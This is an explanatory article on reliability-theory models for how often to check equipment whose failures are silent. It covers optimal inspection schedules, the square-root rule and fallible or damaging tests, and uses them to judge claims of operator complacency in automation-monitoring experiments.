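# When to check a system that fails silently: inspection-interval models and restless bandits as benchmarks for human monitoring

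## What does it mean to check a system whose failures are silent?

A hidden failure is one that gives no sign until someone checks. A standby pump can seize months before anyone needs it, and an automatic controller can stop correcting errors while its panel looks the same as ever. Since the 1960s, reliability theory, the mathematical study of how long things last, has included formulas for when to inspect such equipment. Operations researchers later extended the problem with partially observable Markov decision processes, for a checker who picks up clues between checks, and restless bandits, for a checker who has many systems to look after but can attend to only a few at a time. Psychologists who study the operators of automated plant ask a related question, which is whether a person who missed a failure was checking too little. To answer it, they need to know how much checking would have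 been enough, and they can use the inspection models to calculate that.

### An operator with other work to do

The Multi-Attribute Task battery is a flight simulation that psychologists use to study divided attention. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (Bagheri and Jamieson, 2004) describes a version in which one person has three equally important jobs. The operator uses a joystick to keep an aircraft inside a rectangle on the screen, and a network of eight pumps to keep two fuel tanks between 2,000 and 3,000 gallons. The third job is to watch four engine gauges. When a gauge goes to an abnormal value, the automation normally resets it.

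Sometimes the automation fails to correct an abnormal pointer. The operator knows in advance that this can happen, but no alarm sounds when it does. The operator then has ten seconds to notice the pointer and correct it by hand. If the operator does not respond in time, the pointer returns to normal on its own, and the experimenters record a miss without telling the operator.

This is a small version of a common job. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) wrote that automation leaves the operator to monitor whether the system is working correctly and, if it is not, to take over or call someone more experienced.

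A failure can show on a gauge in plain view and still be hidden from the operator, who may be looking elsewhere. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, argued that for practical purposes a person scanning a large panel handles one source at a time, because accurate reading requires central vision and peripheral vision registers little except movement. While the operator reads one instrument, something critical can happen on another, and a large power station may have thousands of displays and controls. Moray also gives an example in which even looking directly at a display could mislead. A widely used keyboard of the time had a "no scroll" key that an operator could press by accident when resting both hands, and the screen then froze without any indication that it had frozen.

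### Terms and symbols

Five symbols keep the same meaning throughout. The last column gives their values in the simulation, where they have one.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| c | cost of one check | about a second away from the joystick and the pumps |
| k | loss rate: cost per unit of time while a failure goes undetected | none; a miss counts once |
| λ | hazard rate, when it is constant | about 0.2 per minute with the more reliable automation |
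| τ | checking interval: time between two successive checks | the operator's choice |
| w | exposure window: time for which a short-lived failure can be seen before it disappears | 10 seconds |

A check, or inspection, reveals whether the system has failed, either perfectly or with some chance of error. Its cost c can be something other than money. In the simulation, c is whatever goes wrong with the aircraft and the fuel during the look, which Bagheri and Jamieson assume takes one second. On a panel where the operator must call up each variable from a keyboard, c includes the typing.

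The hazard rate is the chance, per unit of time, that a system that still works will fail in the next instant. If T is the time of failure, the hazard rate at time t is the limit of P(t < T ≤ t + Δ | T > t)/Δ as Δ shrinks to zero. When the rate is a constant λ, the probability that the system still works after a time t is e^(−λt), and an old system that still works has the same chance of lasting any given further time as a new one. Many machines wear out, so their hazard rate rises with age.

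The failure rate of 0.2 per minute comes from the design of the experiment. Each ten-minute block contains 16 malfunctions, and the more reliable automation corrects 14 of them (87.5 per cent), leaving two failures. Experimenters call the 87.5 per cent "automation reliability". In reliability theory, "reliability" means the probability that a device survives to a given age, so one figure cannot be substituted for the other.

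Detection delay is the time from a failure to the check that finds it. If the failure persists and does harm at a steady rate k, as a leaking valve does, a delay of length D causes k × D of harm. In the simulation, by contrast, a failure lasts at most ten seconds, and catching it in the ninth second is worth as much as catching it in the first. For short-lived failures like these, the size of w relative to τ matters more than k.

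The two costs trade off because checking more often finds failures sooner but takes more time and attention. If a failure is equally likely to occur at any moment between two checks, it goes undetected for half an interval on average. Going from one check an hour to two cuts the average delay from 30 minutes to 15 and requires one extra check an hour. Going from a check every ten minutes to one every five cuts the delay by only two and a half minutes and takes six extra checks an hour. The optimal interval is the point at which another check would cost more than the delay it saves. A higher λ or k makes that interval shorter, and a higher c makes it longer. As long as checks have any cost, the optimal interval is above zero and some delay remains.

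### Why a missed failure proves little

Because of that remaining delay, the engineering psychologist Neville Moray argued, partly with Toshiyuki Inagaki, that even an optimal checker will miss some signals. He was objecting to researchers who inferred that operators had grown complacent because those working with very reliable automation detected fewer of its failures. As Bagheri and Jamieson report the argument, complacency means checking too little, and a missed signal does not show that. Moray and Inagaki (2000) concluded that nobody can prove complacency without first specifying the optimal behaviour.

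Misses can be weak evidence of how well an operator monitors a system, as an invented example shows. Suppose that an abnormal reading lasts 10 seconds and that, given the operator's other tasks, the best schedule is one brief look every 15 seconds. An operator who follows this schedule catches a failure that begins at a random moment with probability 10/15, or two thirds. If two independent failures occur in a session, this ideal operator misses at least one of them in five sessions out of nine and misses both in one session out of nine. A second operator, who looks only every 30 seconds, catches each failure with probability one third, and so catches both in one session out of nine. An experimenter who has only the detection scores will therefore sometimes rank the second operator above the first. With a record of where they looked, the experimenter could tell them apart within a minute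 or two, but still wouldn't know which of them was looking often enough. The experimenter also needs to know that the best interval is 15 seconds, and that figure has to come from a model.

Detection scores mislead in the other direction as well. An operator who stares at the gauges will catch everything while the aircraft wanders out of its rectangle. Moray (2003) therefore used three labels. A complacent monitor checks less often than the optimum, a eutactic monitor checks at the optimum, and a sceptical monitor checks more often than it. (Eutactic is from the Greek for "well ordered". Bagheri and Jamieson print it as "eutectic", which is a term from metallurgy.)

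This changes the meaning of complacency. Bagheri and Jamieson quote an older definition, from NASA, of self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". That definition describes a state of mind that may affect behaviour. In Moray's usage, whether operators are complacent depends only on whether they check often enough, not on how worried or serene they are. This usage leaves out what the operator was thinking, which investigators often want to know, but it means that "unjustified" is no longer a matter of opinion, because an assumption that all is well is justified until the next check is due.

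Accident investigators rarely have such a standard. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article by an aviation consultancy, reports that when Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch reviewed accidents and incidents to track workers since 2005, it found "complacency and over familiarity" to be a factor in 75 per cent of them, more than any other factor. In one near miss, outside Doncaster in 2015, a team had walked back from its work site that morning without trouble while trains were running, and assumed it could do the same after lunch. All of its members agreed that complacency had played a part. They may have been right, but records of accidents and near misses leave out the teams that took the same walk and met no train, so we cannot tell from them whether the precaution was worth taking on an average day.

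In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki also object that calling behaviour complacent blames the operator for what may be a fault of system design. In the simulation, for example, operators never learn of their misses. They know only about the failures they caught, so anyone who estimates the failure rate from that experience will underestimate it.

The same article describes a proposal by Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant, to drop the label and ask whether the person failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and tolerated it. This distinction fits the notation fairly well. Failing to perceive the risk mostly means believing λ is lower than it is, and tolerating it means setting k low relative to c. Both lengthen the interval, so an observer who knows only how often someone checks cannot tell which one is the cause.

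### The classical models of sampling

Human-factors researchers had models of how often a person should look at an instrument well before this dispute, and any newer benchmark has to improve on them. The best known, by John Senders, applies a theorem from communication engineering. To follow a signal of bandwidth W, the highest frequency at which it fluctuates, one must sample it 2W times a second. A needle that never moves faster than one cycle in ten seconds has a bandwidth of 0.1 hertz, so one must look at it every five seconds. Senders and his colleagues had people watch four voltmeters with different bandwidths and press a button whenever a voltage passed a set limit. Moray reports that beginners looked in many different patterns, some of them simply going round the dials clockwise, but after several hours of practice they looked at each dial about as often as the theorem requires. In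 *On Senders’s models of visual sampling behavior*, Eisma, Hancock and de Winter (2020) restate the central finding as a linear relation between bandwidth and sampling rate, and note that a recent study with modern eye-trackers reproduced it.

The theorem's only input is bandwidth, which makes it a poor fit for hidden failures. When good automation holds a gauge steady, the gauge's bandwidth is close to zero, so the theorem prescribes almost no looks, whether a failure would be trivial or ruinous. Moray added that an operator should adjust the rate of looking for costs and payoffs, but the theorem has no term for them.

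Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added costs to the analysis in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970). The paper considers a supervisor who resets the controls after each sample, using the best information available at that moment. As that information ages, the setting suits the process less well. Sheridan uses Bayesian preposterior analysis to calculate, before a sample is taken, how much it is expected to improve the next decision. The supervisor should wait until that expected improvement is worth the cost of the sample. The calculation requires a statistical description of how the process varies over time, a cost per sample, and a value function that scores how good or bad the control is. Moray points out that working out the interval and keeping track of when it ends give an already busy person an extra task.

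Sheridan's supervisor is much closer to the operator in the simulation than Senders's observer is, but Sheridan's model describes gradual drift in a process that keeps working. To apply it to a controller that breaks, a user would have to supply the hazard rate and the loss from an undetected break, and would then be more or less doing reliability theory.

### Four tests for a sharper benchmark

Whether the inspection models improve on Senders and Sheridan depends on what one asks of a benchmark. Four requirements follow from the difficulties above.

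1. It contains a definition of failure, exact enough for two people with the same record to agree on whether a failure occurred and when it began. Moray's definition from 1980 is a fair start: a permanent change that keeps the outputs out of range for so long that the system needs help from outside. On Senders's voltmeters a reading over the limit was only the ordinary noise at one of its peaks, and nothing had broken.

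2. Its costs are explicit. Anyone who calls an operator complacent should be able to give the values of c and k, or at least their ratio, on which the verdict rests.

3. It yields times for the checks as well as a rate. Four looks a minute, evenly spaced, catch two thirds of the failures that last 10 seconds. The same four looks bunched three seconds apart, with nothing for the rest of the minute, catch fewer than a third.

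4. Some possible behaviour would contradict it. This is harder to meet than it sounds, because almost any checking rate is optimal for some choice of costs, and a researcher who picks the costs after seeing the data can excuse anyone. Sheridan and Rouse (1972), in *Supervisory sampling and control*, avoided the trap by fixing the costs beforehand. Their subjects had to predict a randomly varying signal and paid for each sample as well as for their errors, and they tended to avoid long intervals even when long intervals were optimal. The experimenters then worked out which inputs would have brought each subject's behaviour closest to the optimum, and used the distance from the true inputs as a measure of the error. That was possible only because they had set the true inputs themselves.

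## How often should a single system be checked?

*Optimum checking procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963) set out the hidden-failure problem in the form most later writers have kept. Its model takes the definition of a failure and all costs as given, and the solution is a list of times to check the system.

Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, assumes that a system works at time zero and fails abruptly at a random time T. Only a check reveals the failure. A check takes no time, does not harm the system and always gives the right answer (if checks can err, the calculation changes). The system stays failed until a check finds the failure, and the model ends at that point. The checker cannot know T but knows its distribution F(t), the probability that the system has failed by time t, and the density f(t), the rate at which F grows.

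These assumptions fit a seized standby pump or a controller that has stopped correcting errors. They fit the flight simulation's gauges less well, because a gauge failure lasts at most ten seconds.

### The cost of a schedule

Call the check times x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with x₀ = 0. If the system fails at a time t between xₙ₋₁ and xₙ, the checker makes n checks in all and the failure lasts for xₙ − t. The cost is then cn + k(xₙ − t). Averaging over all possible failure times gives the expected cost of the schedule:

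C = Σ ∫ [cn + k(xₙ − t)] f(t) dt

The sum runs over n = 1, 2, 3, …, and each integral runs from xₙ₋₁ to xₙ. Barlow and his colleagues proved that some schedule minimises C whenever F is continuous and the mean lifetime is finite.

Some reasonable-looking schedules have an infinite expected cost. In Munford's example, a system has a constant hazard rate and is checked at ln 2, ln 3, ln 4 and so on, in multiples of its mean lifetime. With a mean of 1,000 hours, the first three checks come at 693, 1,099 and 1,386 hours. The intervals keep shrinking, and the probability that the system is still working at the nth check is 1/(n + 1). These probabilities add up to infinity, so the expected number of checks is infinite too.

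At the other extreme, one check can be enough. Suppose the system is certain to fail within a time L. Chipoyera (2017) reports in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance* that Barlow and his colleagues showed that a single check at L is optimal exactly when F(t) ≤ 1/[1 + (k/c)(L − t)] at every t up to L. If the failure is equally likely at every moment before L, the condition reduces to kL ≤ c, which means that the largest possible loss is no more than the cost of a check.

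### From one check to the next

To find the best schedule, take the check at xₙ and suppose that the checker postpones it by a very short time d. With probability F(xₙ) − F(xₙ₋₁), the system failed in the interval before that check. The failure then lasts d longer, at a cost of kd. But the system may also fail during the postponement itself, with probability f(xₙ)d. Without the postponement, such a failure would have gone undetected until xₙ₊₁. The postponed check catches it, which saves the price of one check and a delay of about xₙ₊₁ − xₙ. At the optimum the expected loss from postponing equals the expected saving:

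k[F(xₙ) − F(xₙ₋₁)] = f(xₙ)[c + k(xₙ₊₁ − xₙ)]

Solving for the next interval gives the recursion of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan:

xₙ₊₁ − xₙ = [F(xₙ) − F(xₙ₋₁)]/f(xₙ) − c/k

The recursion is easiest to follow for a lifetime that is equally likely to end at any moment in the first 1,000 hours. The fraction on the right is then the length of the previous interval, so each interval is shorter than the one before it by c/k. If a check costs c = 1 and an undetected failure costs k = 5 per hour, c/k is 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. The last check must come at 1,000 hours, when the system is sure to have failed, and the best schedule has 100 checks. The first comes after 19.9 hours, the second 19.7 hours later, and so on down to a final interval of six minutes. The checks are closer together near the end because a system that has lasted 990 hours must fail within the next ten.

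In this example the end point settles everything. Most lifetimes have no such end point, and then the recursion leaves one number open. It gives x₂ from x₁, x₃ from x₂ and x₁, and every later time in the same way, but nothing in it gives x₁. Barlow and his colleagues therefore find x₁ by trial and error:

1. Choose a first value of x₁ at which the expected loss from undetected failure before x₁ equals the cost of a check. In symbols, k∫F(t)dt = c, with the integral running from 0 to x₁.
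2. Compute x₂, x₃ and so on from the recursion.
3. If some interval comes out longer than the one before it, x₁ was too large, so reduce it and start again. If some interval comes out negative, x₁ was too small, so increase it and start again.
4. Stop when the times are as accurate as required.

In step 3, a lengthening interval is a sign of error only if the best intervals never lengthen. To guarantee this, Barlow and his colleagues required f to be a Pólya frequency function of order 2 (PF2), which means that for any fixed a > 0 the ratio f(t − a)/f(t) never falls as t increases. On a logarithmic scale, the graph of f then never bends upwards.

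A PF2 density has a constant or rising hazard rate, so it describes systems that do not improve with age. The normal distribution is PF2, and so are many of the Weibull and gamma distributions that engineers use for wear. The lognormal is not, because its hazard rate rises to a peak and then falls. Machines with early defects, which are most likely to fail in their first weeks, do not have PF2 failure densities either. Munford wrote in 1976 that no theory existed for computing optimal schedules in such cases.

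The trial and error is laborious because the later check times depend so strongly on x₁. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, ran the algorithm for a gamma-distributed lifetime with a mean of 200 time units and printed two of the schedules it produced. The first checks, at 122.889 and 122.941, are about 0.05 time units apart, but the fourteenth, at 898.0 and 962.5, are more than 64 apart. Chipoyera argues that modern computers have removed most of the difficulty. *Two optimization models of the optimum inspection problem* (2005) nevertheless offered simpler methods more than forty years after the original paper.

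### The square-root rule

With a constant hazard rate λ, the trial and error is unnecessary. A system that still works is as good as new, so each successful check puts the checker back in the position of time zero, and all the intervals must be equal. Write τ for their common length. The fraction in the recursion becomes (e^(λτ) − 1)/λ, and the recursion itself becomes

e^(λτ) − 1 − λτ = λc/k

No formula in elementary functions gives τ from this equation, though a computer solves it at once. When λτ is small, the left side is close to (λτ)²/2, and so

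τ ≈ √(2c/(λk))

A rough argument gives the same result. Checks cost c/τ per hour. Failures arrive at a rate of λ per hour, and each goes undetected for τ/2 on average, so delay costs λkτ/2 per hour. The total is smallest when these two costs are equal, at τ = √(2c/(λk)).

If a system fails once in 1,000 hours on average (λ = 0.001 per hour), and c is still 1 and k is still 5, the rule gives an interval of √(2/0.005) = 20 hours. The exact equation gives 19.9. Munford shows that the lowest expected cost is c + kτ, which here is about 100.7 for each failure found. Roughly half of that comes from some 50 checks, and the rest from a mean detection delay of 10 hours.

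The square-root rule becomes less accurate as λc/k rises. This ratio is the cost of a check divided by the loss from a failure that goes undetected for one mean lifetime. According to Munford's figures, the rule overstates the exact interval by about 2 per cent when the ratio is 0.01, 7 per cent when it is 0.1 and 17 per cent when it is 0.5. In the worked example the ratio is 0.0002, and the error is about a third of one per cent.

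The model ends when the checker finds the failure, but the rule can also be used when an operator has the fault repaired and carries on. Munford cites a result by Brender that if repair makes the system as good as new, minimising the long-run cost per hour is the same problem with k replaced by k minus that long-run cost. In the example, the long-run cost, leaving out repairs, is about 0.1 per hour, so the effective loss rate drops from 5 to 4.9 and the interval grows from 19.9 hours to 20.1.

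The other feature, that the model counts the loss from the moment of failure, makes more difference. In many jobs nobody can tell afterwards when the failure occurred. In Munford's example, if a check finds a production line out of order, the factory has to rework or scrap everything made since the previous check, because any of it could be defective. The loss is then k times the whole interval between the two checks, not just the part after the failure. The best interval shrinks to about √(c/(λk)), or 14 hours with the same numbers. Whether a 20-hour interval is too long therefore depends on which losses count.

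### More reliable systems and longer delays

If the system were 100 times more reliable, failing once in 100,000 hours (λ = 0.00001), the best interval would grow tenfold, from about 20 hours to about 200, because the formula takes the square root of λ. A checker who followed the model exactly would then take about 100 hours on average to detect a failure, up from about 10.

The owner of the system is still much better off. Failures are 100 times rarer but last ten times longer, so the share of time the system spends in undetected failure falls from about 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The combined cost of checks and delays falls from about 0.1 per hour to 0.01. But an investigator who looks at only one failure on each system finds a delay of 10 hours on the old one and 100 on the new one, and may well conclude that people have stopped paying attention.

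Checks also find failures less often, about once in 50 checks on the less reliable system and about once in 500 on the more reliable one, because failures are a hundred times rarer while checks are only ten times rarer. Checking will therefore feel more pointless than before, even if the schedule has been relaxed correctly.

Keeping the mean delay at 10 hours on the more reliable system would require a check every 20 hours. That means about 5,000 checks for each failure found, at a cost of about 5,000, to cut the average delay loss per failure from about 500 to about 50. The 200-hour schedule costs about 1,000 per failure in total. The 20-hour interval would be right only if k were 100 times higher, at 500 per hour. Such a loss rate is quite possible for a system that can kill people, and in that case the extra reliability would not justify checking less often than every 20 hours.

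### Checking a system that ages

If a system wears out, its hazard rate r(t) = f(t)/(1 − F(t)) rises with age, and no single interval is right for its whole life. Keller (1974) avoided the recursion by treating checks as a continuous flow. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* assumes that checks are so frequent that a smooth function n(t), the inspection density, can describe them. (The paper also has a minimax solution for a checker who does not know the probability of failure.)

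At age t the interval between checks is about 1/n(t), so a failure at that age goes undetected for about 1/(2n(t)). The checker pays for the checks at age t only if the system has survived that long, which has probability 1 − F(t). The expected cost of the whole schedule is then

C = ∫ [c·n(t)(1 − F(t)) + k·f(t)/(2n(t))] dt

Keller minimised this with the calculus of variations, but here the method comes down to choosing the best n separately at each age. Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives c(1 − F(t)) = k·f(t)/(2n²), and hence

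n(t) = √(k·r(t)/(2c))

With a constant hazard rate, 1/n is √(2c/(λk)), which is the square-root rule again. If the hazard rate rises as the system ages, checks become more frequent in proportion to the square root of the hazard rate, so a fourfold hazard rate doubles the density of checks.

Suppose a system's hazard rate is proportional to its age and reaches 0.001 per hour at 1,000 hours, with c = 1 and k = 5 as before. The density then gives an interval of 40 hours at an age of 250 hours, 20 hours at 1,000 hours, and 14 hours at 2,000 hours, an age that only one system in seven reaches.

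To turn the density into check times, Keller placed each check 1/n after the previous one. Munford points out that this fails for many ageing systems. If the hazard rate is zero when the system is new, the density is zero too, and the first check never comes. He instead adds up the density over time and schedules a check whenever the total reaches a whole number. In the example, this puts the first three checks at about 97, 153 and 201 hours.

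How closely checks should be spaced depends on the system's age, which a good result does not change. An operator who finds an old pump in order learns that it was working at the time of the check, but the check does not lower its hazard rate. So a long run of good checks on an ageing system is no reason to check less often.

### Three shortcuts and what they cost

Kaio and Osaki used Keller's density and set check times from its running total. They compared this method with the exact method and two other shortcuts.

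Munford and Shahani proposed timing the checks so that a system working at one check always has the same probability, p, of failing before the next. The check times follow from F(xₙ) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Finding the failure then takes 1/p checks on average, and the expected cost depends only on p, so the checker only has to find the best p. The method requires no condition on the density. A person could almost apply the rule by feel, checking whenever the chance of a failure since the last check reaches a fixed level. For a system with a constant hazard rate, the rule gives exactly the optimal schedule. In the 20-hour example, p is about 2 per cent.

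Nakagawa and Yasui ran the original recursion backwards. They picked a late check time by which the system had almost certainly failed, roughly guessed the last interval, and computed the earlier times one by one until they reached zero. This works because an error grows when the recursion runs forwards and shrinks when it runs backwards. With a constant hazard rate of 0.001, for example, starting with a first interval of 21 hours instead of the correct 19.9 gives a second of 21.02 and a third of 21.04, each further from the right value.

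In Kaio and Osaki's comparison, the lifetime follows a gamma distribution with shape 2 and a mean of 200 time units, a check costs c = 20, and an undetected failure costs k = 1 per time unit. One check therefore costs as much as 20 time units of undetected failure, a tenth of the mean lifetime, so the optimal checker makes fewer than three checks per failure on average.

| Schedule | First check | Fifth check | Tenth check | Expected cost | Excess over optimum |
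|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow, Hunter and Proschan | 122.9 | 402.6 | 709.5 | 95.11 | – |
| Nakagawa and Yasui | 126.2 | 405.4 | 715.1 | 95.13 | 0.03% |
| Munford and Shahani | 130.7 | 395.6 | 676.0 | 95.39 | 0.3% |
| Kaio and Osaki | 113.9 | 415.1 | 758.0 | 95.54 | 0.5% |

All three shortcuts come within half a per cent of the optimum, although their timing differs visibly. Kaio and Osaki's first check is 7 per cent too early because they treat a failure as equally likely at any point in an interval. A new system of this kind rarely fails at once, so its early failures tend to come late in the first interval and go undetected for less time than Kaio and Osaki assume. Munford and Shahani's first check is 6 per cent too late because a new system takes a long time to reach the fixed probability p, and their rule doesn't account for failures lasting longer in longer intervals.

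By the tenth check, these two schedules are more than a full interval apart. That hardly affects the cost, because only about one system in ninety is still working after nine checks. For the same reason, the two runs of the exact algorithm that drifted 64 time units apart differ in cost by 0.1 per cent. That difference is too small to rank them, because Kaio and Osaki stopped counting costs once 99.9 per cent of failures had occurred, and the costs they left out are about as large as the difference.

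They advised using whichever method is convenient, and they preferred their own. *Comparison of inspection policies* (1989) reaches the same conclusion for both Weibull and gamma lifetimes, which is stronger support than one lifetime distribution and one pair of costs would provide.

A checker who ignores ageing still does fairly well in this example. For equal intervals on a system whose hazard rate starts at zero, Munford derives the approximation √(2c·E(T)/k), where E(T) is the mean lifetime. With Kaio and Osaki's numbers, this gives an interval of 89 time units and an expected cost of about 99.7, which is 4 to 5 per cent above the optimum. The rule requires only the mean lifetime and the two costs.

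### Judging a person against a flat optimum

The costs are so close because expected cost changes little near the best checking interval. With a constant hazard rate, checking at m times the best interval gives about (m + 1/m)/2 times the lowest expected cost. In the 20-hour example (λ = 0.001, c = 1, k = 5), the expected costs per failure found are as follows.

| Checking interval (hours) | Cost of checks | Cost of delay | Total |
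|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200.5 | 12.5 | 213.0 |
| 10 | 100.5 | 25.0 | 125.5 |
| 20 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 100.7 |
| 40 | 25.5 | 100.7 | 126.2 |
| 80 | 13.0 | 202.7 | 215.7 |

Anyone who checks at intervals of between 13 and 31 hours pays at most 10 per cent more than the minimum. This is a problem for the labels that Moray proposed. If "complacent" means checking less often than the optimum, a person who checks every 21 hours is complacent, one who checks every 19 is a sceptic, and hardly anyone is eutactic, even though the difference between the two schedules costs their employer almost nothing. The labels need a margin, and the natural way to set one is by cost. For instance, people could be called complacent only if their schedule costs over 10 per cent more than the minimum. That threshold is arbitrary, but it is explicit.

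An observer should also compare how often a person and the optimal schedule check at a given age of the system, rather than compare their check times one by one. Kaio and Osaki's table contains four schedules with practically indistinguishable costs, yet their tenth checks differ enough that an observer comparing them would report a serious lapse.

The flatness also helps the person who sets the benchmark, because the inputs need not be accurate. The best interval is proportional to the square root of c/(λk), so someone who overestimates the hazard rate by a factor of four will recommend an interval half as long as the best one, at about 25 per cent more cost. An error of 20 per cent in λ makes no practical difference. *A Note on Computing Periodic Inspection Policies* reports a simple approximation for equal intervals that avoids the numerical search needed to find the exact interval, and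 its expected costs are typically well within 1 per cent of optimal. Chipoyera, who studied systems that run for a fixed period, found that evenly spaced checks are not always the most profitable, even when the hazard rate is constant, but that they may lose little for Weibull lifetimes.

The same square root makes it hard to infer an operator's beliefs from the checking interval alone. Suppose an operator checks every 40 hours when the model's optimum is 20. That interval would be optimal for someone who thought the failure rate was a quarter of its true value, or who thought an undetected failure was a quarter as harmful as it is. It would also fit someone who had the right values but was a little careless, since the longer interval is only modestly worse.

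None of this justifies large departures from the optimal interval. A checker who waits 200 hours when the optimum is 20 incurs about five times the minimum cost, which is beyond any reasonable margin.

The optimum is also not flat for every system. Munford calculated the penalty for using the square-root approximation on systems with Weibull lifetimes. When the hazard rate rises with the cube of age and a check costs 40 per cent of the loss from a failure that goes undetected for one characteristic life (the age by which 63 per cent of such systems have failed), the approximate interval costs 22 per cent more than the best equal interval. Most of these systems fail at about the same age, and when checks are this expensive the first should come after that age. When a check costs 50 per cent of that loss, the approximation puts the first check at 0.95 characteristic lives, when just over half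 the systems have failed, while the best interval puts it at 1.27, when more than nine in ten have. At 10 per cent, the penalty rounds to zero. The cost of a glance at a gauge is usually far lower than that, so the flat curve applies to most human monitoring.

Finally, only the total cost is flat, not its two parts. In the table, lengthening the interval from 20 hours to 40 raises the total by a quarter, but it halves the cost of checks and doubles the cost of delay. If one person does the checking and other people suffer from the failures, the checker saves 25 units of effort and the others lose 50. Whether the longer interval is a trivial deviation or a serious one then depends on whose costs the benchmark counts, which can't be decided mathematically.

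## What changes when a check can err, or when harm needs a second event?

The schedules so far assume that a check takes no time, does no damage and always gives the right answer. Few real checks are like that. *A quickest detection problem with false negatives* (2022) cites a figure that PCR tests can miss up to one infection in ten, and a mechanic who tests a standby pump can forget to reopen a valve. The schedules also assume that harm builds up at a rate of k per hour after a failure, but a hospital's failed backup generator does no harm until the mains supply fails. Each of these complications can change the best checking interval, some by shortening it and others by lengthening it.

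### Checks that can give the wrong answer

Suppose that a check overlooks an existing failure with probability b, and reports a failure in a working system with probability a. Write p for the belief just before the check, meaning the probability, given everything observed so far, that the system has failed. After a reading of "all well", Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

p′ = pb/[pb + (1 − p)(1 − a)]

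The numerator is the chance that the system has failed and the check misses the failure. The denominator is the total chance that the check reads "all well". If b is zero, p′ is also zero, and with a constant hazard rate the checker is in the same position as at time zero. If b is above zero, some doubt remains after every good reading.

Kaio and Osaki calculated the best schedule for a system with a constant hazard rate of 0.02 per hour (they give no unit of time, so hours are assumed here). A check costs 10 and an undetected failure costs 4 per hour. The checks miss one failure in ten and never raise a false alarm. In the best schedule, the first check comes at 15.11 hours and each later check comes 13.37 hours after the one before.

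The first interval is longer because it is the only one that starts from certainty that the system is working. From there, the probability that the system has failed takes 15.11 hours to reach 26 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a good reading then lowers it to 3.4 per cent, so it takes only 13.37 hours to reach 26 per cent again. The same cycle follows each later good reading. In effect, the optimal checker looks whenever the probability reaches 26 per cent.

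Kaio and Osaki give an expected cost of 77.48 for this schedule, and a direct calculation gives the same figure. With perfect checks, the best interval would be 15.02 hours and the expected cost about 70.1, so a miss rate of 10 per cent raises the expected cost by about 11 per cent.

Higher miss rates matter more. If misses are independent of one another, a failure lasts for b/(1 − b) extra intervals on average, and the mean detection delay grows from τ/2 to τ(1 + b)/(2(1 − b)). The square-root rule gives an interval shorter by a factor of √((1 − b)/(1 + b)), which also appears in Kaio and Osaki's inspection density for fallible checks. In the earlier example with a 20-hour interval (λ = 0.001, c = 1, k = 5), if checks miss half of all failures, the best interval falls to about 11.5 hours, but the mean delay still rises from 10 hours to 17. A person who follows the model exactly with such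 a poor instrument will therefore check about 1.7 times as often as a person with a perfect one, and still find failures later on average.

False alarms make reports of failure less reliable. The probability that a reported failure is real is p(1 − b)/[p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a]. If both error rates are 10 per cent and the checker looks when the believed probability of failure is 26 per cent, about three reports in four are real. On a system 100 times more reliable, the checker would look when that probability is about 3 per cent, and fewer than one report in four would be real. The cost of a false alarm depends on how people respond. Kaio and Osaki assume that people retire the system, and include a charge for its lost remaining life. But the costs they print for these cases can't be right. For a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, they give a total of 13.68, less than half the cost of the checks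 alone.

When a system ages, its hazard rate keeps changing, so the belief after a good reading no longer settles into a cycle. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* (Parmigiani, 1996) solves this case exactly for checks that can err and take time, and for any lifetime distribution. It uses dynamic programming, which finds the best action now by assuming that all later actions will also be the best ones. As in the original model of Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, an extra step is needed to find the right starting values.

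Looking more often makes up for misses only if each look is a new chance to find the failure. An operator who reads a frozen screen ten times learns no more than one who reads it once. Extra looks may also fail to help participants in monitoring experiments who look at a gauge without noticing its reading, since one cause may produce several misses in a row.

### Checks that take time or do damage

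Some equipment can't do its job during a test. Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely (1981), in *Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing*, studied standby components in nuclear power stations that cannot respond to an emergency while a test is in progress. If each test lasts d hours, the component is out of action for about

λτ/2 + d/τ

of the time. The first term comes from hidden failures and the second from the tests. The sum is smallest at τ = √(2d/λ).

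This is the square-root rule with c replaced by d and k replaced by 1. Both losses are hours without protection, so nobody has to decide what an hour of protection is worth relative to the price of a test. Two people with the same records will therefore get the same answer, which makes this a good case for anyone who wants a benchmark with explicit losses.

In one example, a component fails once in 10,000 hours on average and a test takes ten hours. The best interval between tests is 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the time out of action within 10 per cent of the minimum, so the curve is as flat as the cost curve was. If an operator can usually pull the component out of the test in an emergency, Lofgren and his colleagues multiply the test duration, d, by the probability that the attempt fails. If that probability is one in ten, the ten-hour test counts as one hour,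 and the best interval drops to 141 hours.

Tests can also cause damage. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare list failures that the test itself causes, defects that lead to failure later, mistakes in disconnecting and reconnecting the component, and tests of the wrong component. The effect on the inspection interval depends on how long the damage lasts.

If a check causes immediate and obvious harm, the expected harm adds to the cost of the check. Suppose that in the 20-hour example one check in 1,000 shuts down a factory, at a cost of 1,000. The expected cost of a check rises from 1 to 2, and the best interval grows from 20 hours to 28.

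*Human error considerations in determining the optimum test interval* finds that the best interval is shorter when inspectors overlook failures more often, but longer when they more often leave a good system broken without knowing it. The second effect is small if the next check finds the damage. Suppose one check in 100 leaves the system broken. Halving the interval doubles the number of such accidents but halves the time each one lasts, so the system spends about 1 per cent of its time broken by inspectors regardless of the interval. The best interval grows by only half of one per cent. Lofgren and his colleagues also note that failures caused by testing do not change their intervals if the chance of causing one does not depend on the interval.

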